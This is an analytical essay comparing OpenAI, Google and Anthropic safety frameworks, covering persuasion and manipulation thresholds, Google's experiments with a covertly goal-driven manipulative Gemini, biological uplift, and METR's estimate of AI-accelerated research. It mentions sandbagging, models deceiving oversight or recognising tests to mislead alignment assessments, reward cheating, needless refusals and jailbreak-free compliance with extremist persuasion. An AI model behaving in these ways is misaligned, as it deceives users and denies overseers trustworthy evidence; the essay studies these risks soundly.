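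Repeatability is the second advantage. Somebody who doubts a benchmark result can run the same prompts again, and a developer can check whether an update made its model worse. But fixed prompts become less useful over time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page covers 81 models on 450 prompts that test for needless refusals. It lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the scores no longer separate the best models. Private test items stay useful longer, but outsiders have to trust the company that wrote them. A sensible compromise would be to publish old items when new ones replace them.

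Benchmarks can also give early warning. A company that reads about the deleted file can restrict what its own agents may delete before it loses anything. It is much less certain how well safety scores predict harm in general. Wang and colleagues compared benchmark results with other tests, such as fictional scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail, and acknowledged that none of these tests can be used to estimate harm in actual use. Checking how well the scores predict harm would require incident records that include which model was involved and how many people were using it.

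## Persuasion and manipulation at OpenAI and Google

Artificial Analysis left manipulation out of its safety index because the right answer is often a matter of judgement. Developers face the same difficulty in their safety frameworks, and two of the largest have made opposite choices. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk from December 2023 until April 2025. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

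### Four levels of persuasion

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The category covered content that convinces people to change their beliefs or to act on them. OpenAI set the risk levels by the kind of human persuasion that a model could match with almost no effort. Strong persuasion is normally scarce because it takes work, such as a long one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but a model can produce any amount of content up to its own level of persuasiveness.

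| Level | What the model's content can match | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human writing or conversation, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet | Campaigns and scammers would gain a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
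| Critical | Nothing human: it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It could be a weapon for controlling states or extracting secrets |

OpenAI promised to run the same tests on each model before and after adding safeguards, including on versions trained specially for the misuse being tested. Tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) counted towards the persuasion rating. A model could go on sale only if it rated medium or lower in every category with safeguards in place. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI published findings for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5, all released under these rules. If OpenAI followed the rules, it rated none of the six above medium for persuasion.

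Testers can check for the medium level by showing some people an op-ed and others a model's text, then comparing how far opinions move. They have no obvious way to detect the high level, which is the rating that would have blocked a release. Nobody can recruit a control group of country-wide change agents, and such people usually have their effect over years and through large followings. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative.

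### What OpenAI tracks since 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms elsewhere. To become a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and required safeguards, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

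1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would reach the size given above.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

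The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also created a list of "Research Categories" for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI promises to work out how these capabilities could lead to severe harm and to improve the tests for them.

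Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI now deals with it through the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. Two of the research categories still cover parts of the old persuasion category, but neither covers persuading voters or customers. Long-range autonomy includes social engineering when a model needs it for a task such as a cyberattack, and undermining safeguards includes deceiving the systems that oversee the model.

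### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and did not specify which ones they fail.

Persuasion seems to meet the first criterion, which requires only a path to serious harm, however unlikely. OpenAI described several such paths in 2023, including interference with elections. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) adds that terrorist groups could use cheap, personalised AI persuasion to radicalise vulnerable people.

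Whether persuasion meets the measurability criterion is arguable. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changes someone's mind, but that is weak evidence of whether a model could change the outcome of an election. Written biology tests are also far removed from the harm, although laboratory uplift studies get closer to it. If "closely" in the criterion is read strictly, persuasion fails and biology passes by a smaller margin than one might expect.

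Persuasion probably fell furthest short on the third criterion, because OpenAI mentions its definition of severe harm in the same sentence as the exclusion. A manipulated election kills nobody directly and has no dollar value, so it counts only if it leads to something like a war or an economic collapse. Fraud fits the definition better because the losses are in money, but a scam that took $10,000 from each victim would need 20 million victims to reach $200 billion. Persuasion could easily have met the criterion if OpenAI had measured harm differently, such as by the number of people whose government changed because of a covert campaign.

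Persuasion should meet OpenAI's novelty criterion. Propaganda is ancient, but the criterion's wording allows for outcomes that are new in scale or cost, and the 2023 persuasion category was based entirely on falling cost. A dozen people who can hold a million private conversations at once have a capability that no group of that size had in 2021.

Persuasion does badly on the last of OpenAI's criteria, which requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. It mostly works slowly, and people can respond to it. Journalists expose campaigns, platforms close accounts, and voters change their minds again. But an election result usually stands for years, and fraud victims often never recover their money. AI self-improvement isn't instantaneous either, but OpenAI included it because the harm might be impossible to remedy.

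So persuasion fails on speed, fails on severity as OpenAI defines it, and may fail on measurability.

### When only measurable risks count

A good argument for requiring measurability is that a company's promise to stop at a certain level means very little if the company cannot detect that level, as the "country-wide change agent" shows. OpenAI also says it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up, which favours automated tests over months of work with human participants.

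Whether a risk can be measured depends partly on how much effort goes into measuring it. Tests tend to improve when somebody has to run them, and a developer that drops a category loses its main reason to fund better ones. The criterion covers what OpenAI "can construct or adopt", so a risk could also become measurable because a competitor published a method. Google did roughly this for manipulation in March 2026, when it released the materials for its experiments on human participants.

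The research categories are a sensible answer to this problem, because they keep poorly measured risks on a list while the science improves. This makes the treatment of persuasion harder to explain. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research list partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, yet it left persuasion off the list, even though researchers can study it with volunteers and a questionnaire. If OpenAI applied its criteria consistently, I think severity explains the difference.

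### The dispute over the removal

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change in Fortune under a headline saying that OpenAI no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The headline describes the framework fairly, although OpenAI still prohibits some of the conduct and looks for it.

The strongest objection is that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society, as the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) points out. OpenAI's criteria are poorly suited to such cumulative harm because they prioritise harm that is sudden and easy to count in deaths or dollars.

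OpenAI's main defence is that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It cites its work with C2PA, a coalition concerned with the origin of media, and its support for state laws on labelling AI content. Labels may help against fake photographs, but they do much less against a chatbot that talks someone into a bad investment, because the victim may already know it is a chatbot.

Misuse investigations are a better defence because they can find campaigns against real targets, which no laboratory study can do. But they begin after release, and they don't produce a rating that could delay a launch. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a high persuasion rating would have stopped one.

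Outside testing also offers OpenAI some support. Kowal and colleagues measured whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. In February 2026 they reported that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any jailbreak. OpenAI, which had dropped persuasion from its framework, did better on this test than Google, which had just added manipulation. Evidently a company can train a model to refuse such requests without having a framework category for them.

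This evidence shows whether models try to persuade, not whether they change people's minds, and refusals on extreme topics may reveal little about how models handle ordinary politics. In the same researchers' August 2025 tests, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial subjects.

### Google's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its manipulation threshold on 22 September 2025, in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026 and was still the latest version in late September (Rijo, 2026).

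Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google doesn't define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars, so its threshold is harder to check than OpenAI's but can more easily cover harms like a corrupted election. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

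Google sets an "alert threshold" somewhat below the real one, to give warning before a model reaches it. If a model reaches the real threshold, Google has to prepare a safety case, an argument that the risk is now acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. Google may consider whether competitors' models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. A competitor that neglects manipulation could therefore make it easier for Google to release a manipulative model.

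Version 3.1 raised the recommended protection of model weights for manipulation, cyber and CBRN to "Security Level 2+", which is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. Google decided against stronger protection for manipulation because the harm develops more slowly and society can defend itself. Nearly the same considerations count against persuasion under OpenAI's fifth criterion, but Google used them to choose lighter protection while continuing to test. That seems the better use, because a slow harm leaves more time to respond only if someone notices it.

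The same update created a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google defined one threshold for CBRN and one for models that might undermine human control, but none for manipulation. This gap is odd because much of the harm from manipulation would probably fall in this tier. Google says it may add more thresholds.

### Experiments with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts. They distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to subvert another person's judgement, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

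Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided flip cards, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In both chat conditions the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Only one version was instructed to use manipulative tactics, while the other was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

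Participants then rated their view again and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or putting part of a small bonus towards a cause, a fund or a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards. The table shows how the two chat conditions compared with the cards.

| Domain | Existing belief grew stronger | Belief flipped | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
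|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More often with both versions | More often with both | More often with both | No significant difference |
| Finance | More often with both, most with manipulative instructions | More often with both | No significant difference | More often with both |
| Health | Less often without manipulative instructions | More often with manipulative instructions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

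Changing people's beliefs does not reliably change their behaviour. In health, the instructed model reversed more people's preferences between supplements but had no detectable effect on whether they would spend money or consult an adviser, a difference that a questionnaire alone would have missed.

The researchers measured attempts at manipulation separately from their effects. They used another language model to check replies in the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the instructed model and 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so counting tactics is a poor substitute for measuring results, at least in this domain.

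Results also differed between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed statistically significant differences. A developer that tests only British volunteers may therefore get results that don't hold elsewhere.

The outcome measure does not match the definition. It counts participants who changed their minds because the model gave them good reasons the same as participants it frightened, which is why the researchers call it "persuasive efficacy". This breadth may be an advantage. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which AI's persuasive power came mainly from the amount of factual information in its replies. A model that swayed voters with carefully selected true facts might not count as manipulative, but it would have counted under OpenAI's 2023 category and would still show up in Google's outcome figures.

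The largest limitation is that researchers cannot ethically cause volunteers serious financial harm to test whether a model could, so they observe what people do with a bonus of a few dollars and extrapolate. More participants would make estimates of the small effects more precise but would not make the extrapolation much more reliable. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google's summary of the work, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google plans to study audio, video and AI agents next.

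### From the experiments to release decisions

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller experiment that informed the decision to release Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 610 participants in Britain, 421 talked to a chatbot given adversarial instructions and 189 read flashcards. On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did. Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models and concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold.

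The comparison between models is weaker evidence than it sounds. If Google split the 421 people evenly between the two models, and about half of them changed their minds, the experiment would probably miss a difference smaller than about 14 percentage points. Several generations of models could each improve by less than that without any one comparison raising concern. Comparing every model with the same flashcards would help if Google also published the effect size that triggers an alert.

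Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. But Google's framework addresses people who misuse a model to manipulate others, so its threshold is based mainly on how effective the manipulation is. The increase in frequency therefore had little bearing on release. An ordinary user who asks for neutral help and gets an appeal to fear has some reason to object to this approach.

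Google also reported that outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. Kowal and colleagues found almost complete compliance in the same model. Both results can be correct, since the testers used different prompts and standards for a bad reply, but someone who read only one report would get a very different impression of the model from someone who read only the other.

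Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still covers manipulation at length. The assessment against the manipulation threshold runs about eleven pages, compared with about five for CBRN and two for cyber, and a separate section covers testing by outsiders. However, the chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on cyber and CBRN but none on manipulation. Those sections cover whether safeguards apply to the right requests and withstand jailbreaks. The same questions matter for manipulation, particularly after Kowal and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Pro.

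### Manipulation returns to OpenAI's documents

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. These include a California law and the European Union's code of practice, which requires developers to assess harmful manipulation. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

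OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also sets a lower bar for serious harm. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it defines systemic risk in terms of foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's figures are thousands of deaths or grave injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars. The lower bar does less to bring manipulation into scope than cyberattacks, because a year of separate scams is hard to describe as a single incident and a manipulated election damages no property.

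OpenAI's new governance document brings manipulation back as a category with defined levels, which is a real change from April 2025. It does not by itself bring back the testing OpenAI committed to in 2023, when it said it would rate every frontier model for persuasion and withhold any that rated too high. In 2026 OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach and the governance document as an application of the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The April 2025 version of the framework has no persuasion threshold, so OpenAI would need to get its manipulation tests from somewhere else, and Google's published materials would be an obvious place to start.

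A restored test would score each new model against something people understand, such as a human-written op-ed, and attach a consequence to a bad score. Publishing the results matters too. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. If OpenAI doesn't publish its assessments of manipulation, the public will learn no more about how persuasive its models are from a legal duty to assess it than it did from the usage rules.

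## Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers only catastrophic risks and has no threshold for manipulation. The company leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on societal impacts. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on Anthropic's policy page when the page was last updated on 2 December.

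Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems. It uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. The plain meaning can cover a disaster that kills nobody directly, such as the collapse of the banking system. But it is harder to apply than OpenAI's figures of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and careful readers could easily disagree about whether a month-long national power cut would count.

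The policy has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic sets out its own plan and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

| Threshold | What crosses it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | A model that significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it | Keep its present protections or better ones, including filters on conversations and rewards for finding jailbreaks |
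| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model that lets a well-funded team do without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | A heavily used system with sensitive access that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much likelier | Publish what it knows about the system's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
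| Automated research | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that probably comes from automation | Log and monitor all critical AI development, research much stronger security, and publish reports with outside review |

Only the threshold for novel weapons indicates a scale of harm, covering weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. The misalignment threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do, so the same model could meet the threshold inside Anthropic, where it helps to train its successors, but not in a school.

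None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google both track. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, but a case study written after an attack cannot delay the release of the model used in it.

### From safety levels to written arguments

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with a fixed list of controls that were required once a model reached the relevant threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) replaced this arrangement with version 3.0 on 24 February. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable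 given the benefits. It uses the old levels only as names for protections already in place.

Anthropic's reason is that a list of controls for future models is too rigid. It had already loosened its testing rules in October 2024, when it dropped requirements to devote 1% of compute to drawing out a model's abilities and to keep a sixfold buffer below a threshold. It explained then that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how big the buffer should be. That was probably true, but an outsider could have checked whether Anthropic had kept to a sixfold buffer, and nobody can check a "strong argument" in the same way. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

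Anthropic's new reports cover things that test scores leave out, such as who might misuse a model, which safeguards would stop them, and what happens if those safeguards fail. Anthropic has to explain this reasoning in each report and disclose noteworthy cases where its practice departed from the previous report. It also has to say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky.

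Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic formalised the misalignment argument more than the other two. The misalignment argument consists of eight numbered claims. The third is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It has four sub-claims, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately hostile training, the training process itself and an alignment assessment. Each sub-claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

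Anthropic's reasons are each weak, and they might all fail together, so they may not add up to a strong one. A model that recognised tests could mislead the alignment assessment, and if its predecessors had done the same, Anthropic's experience with them would be falsely reassuring too. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is questionable reassurance because the policy warns that AI systems may one day be able to manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

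Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report's argument is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already create. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the added transparency but points out that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but it worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. That worry looks well founded. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also loosened or dropped pledges to pause.

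### Measuring biological uplift

Anthropic's first threshold depends on whether a model would "significantly help" someone with basic training. The usual measure of help is uplift:

uplift = performance with the model − performance without it

Suppose 160 volunteers attempt a laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Half have only web search, and 16 of those 80 succeed. The other half also have the model, and 28 succeed. The success rates are 20% and 35%, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. One could also say, from the same data, that the model made success 1.75 times as likely, which sounds more alarming.

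With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points. With 40 people in each group and the same success rates, it would run from about −4 to 34, and the effect would not be statistically significant. A study reported to have "found no uplift" may therefore have been too small to detect any. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so many will be small.

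The result also depends on which tools the comparison group has. Suppose search engines improve, perhaps because they include AI answers, and the group without the model starts to succeed 30% of the time. The uplift falls from 15 points to 5, although the model is as useful to a terrorist as before. Anthropic partly guards against this in its threshold for novel weapons by suggesting a comparison with a world with AI models no better than the best of 2023. OpenAI chose the tools of 2021 as its baseline. With a fixed baseline, improvements in other tools don't lower the measured uplift, but the baseline gets harder to recreate each year, since testers can't easily give volunteers the internet of 2023.

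A bigger difficulty is that building a weapon takes many steps, so a modest uplift on one step can understate the danger. If the model raised the chance of success from 20% to 35% on each of four independent steps, the chance of completing all four would rise from 0.16% to 1.5%, more than nine times as high. Now add a fifth step, such as obtaining a restricted material, where the model is no help and the chance of success is 1%. The chance of completing the whole project would still rise about ninefold, but only from about 1 in 62,500 to 1 in 6,700. Whether that is small enough depends on how many people try, which uplift trials don't measure.

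A good trial shows that particular people, with a particular model and limited time, did better or worse on a proxy for part of the job. That is useful evidence about the first threshold but much weaker evidence about the second, which concerns teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes who want to make something new. Researchers can't ethically test whether a model would help such teams succeed, and there are only a few hundred of the specialists whom the model would have to replace.

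Anthropic uses "uplift" in another sense in its reports on misuse, to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it. This is closer to what the public cares about. But an attack has no control group, so an investigator has to judge how much harm the attacker would have caused without AI.

### A threshold for the speed of research

Uplift compares people with and without a model. Anthropic's automated-research threshold makes a similar comparison for a whole company.

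One of the two ways a company can cross this threshold is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR also acknowledged that its tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, so it based its judgement partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

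The other way is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

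Because progress compounds, doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain, as much as two normal years.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. In the July version, it clarified that the threshold does not apply if progress is steady but would have slowed without AI. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, which a steady pace would not show. The reasoning is sound, but the exclusion means that AI could account for half of progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

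### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic for the eleven weeks ending 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

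| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Scores of Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

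METR offers two explanations for the lowest central figure, 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

These numbers are impressive for a question that nobody outside the company could previously study, but 2 falls well inside the confidence interval, so they can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed that line. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how far the findings apply to messier work.

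METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Taken literally, this would mean that AI supplied 0.8 of the increase in pace from 1 to 2, and that the pace without AI would now be 1.2. Anthropic's policy requires double the rate expected *without* AI, which would be 2.4, as well as double the old record. On this reading, Anthropic would fall short of its threshold even at METR's central estimate. Because the 80% is only a guess, this calculation proves little about Anthropic, but it does suggest that the wording of the definition can determine whether a company meets the threshold.

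Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the policy more simply, as twice the fastest pace before AI contributed much, and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, did not see the unredacted version and wrote in a personal capacity. Most of the essay is about how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. The argument has three steps:

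1. Capabilities grow through more compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. In Anthropic's example, an 81-fold gain with compute still tripling leaves a 27-fold gain for algorithms. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms would have to improve at three times their old pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need compute. If the two matter equally, progress goes up with the square root of labour. Researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.
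3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the new pace for several months would take more labour still, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which fits the speed-up required under the square-root rule. This agreement is weaker support than it looks. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey there provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. The square-root rule is also an assumption. If experiments matter more than labour, the required speed-up is even larger and it is harder to believe that researchers have achieved it.

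### The August report and the November filing

In its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) noted that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, which is one reason to take the claim seriously.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

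METR was right about this. "Less than two" describes 1.3 as well as 1.97, and the difference matters a great deal when the threshold is 2. However, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

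Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't investigate much further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because a safety policy shouldn't lead a company to publish a detailed account of how to double the pace of AI research, but secrecy also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the rest, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

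The next development came in a document for investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of its prospectus:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
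- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

A day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, which is about a trend rather than a single model. Acting on expectations is also sensible, because by the time benchmarks show a faster trend, the research behind it is already over. But as Zinner notes, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

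Reaching the threshold triggers Anthropic's own plan but does not oblige the company to stop. The plan includes an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic logs all critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic would have to delay development only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor that would soon have one could already make a strong safety case and Anthropic could not match them. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case of its own. The first condition is unlikely to apply because OpenAI and Google are close behind, and the second is hard to satisfy while developers disclose so little. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, but it does not commit to one.

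### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure of how far AI has advanced. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

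perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each correct next word)

A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. In practice, the units are fragments of words. Anyone with the model and an agreed text can compute perplexity, so it is far more exact than "dramatic acceleration".

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. If the first objection is right, perplexity has poor construct validity as a measure of capability,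 however precise it is. The third matters because companies could use reinforcement learning to pursue the same abilities despite a limit on how well models predict text, and a model trained heavily on rewards may learn to cheat for them.

These objections apply partly to Anthropic's own threshold. METR's public estimate relied on an index of benchmarks, which developers can game too. A combination of measures would be harder to game than any one of them, but someone would have to decide what to do when the measures give conflicting results.

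### Safe models and safe companies

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Its signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), and the organisers counted over a thousand signatures within a week. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause.

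This accusation is about a company, so no test of a model could refute it. A developer might release only well-behaved models and still make the world more dangerous by forcing its competitors to hurry. METR's judgement that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk is therefore compatible with the accusation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the critics some support, interpreting the prospectus to mean that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

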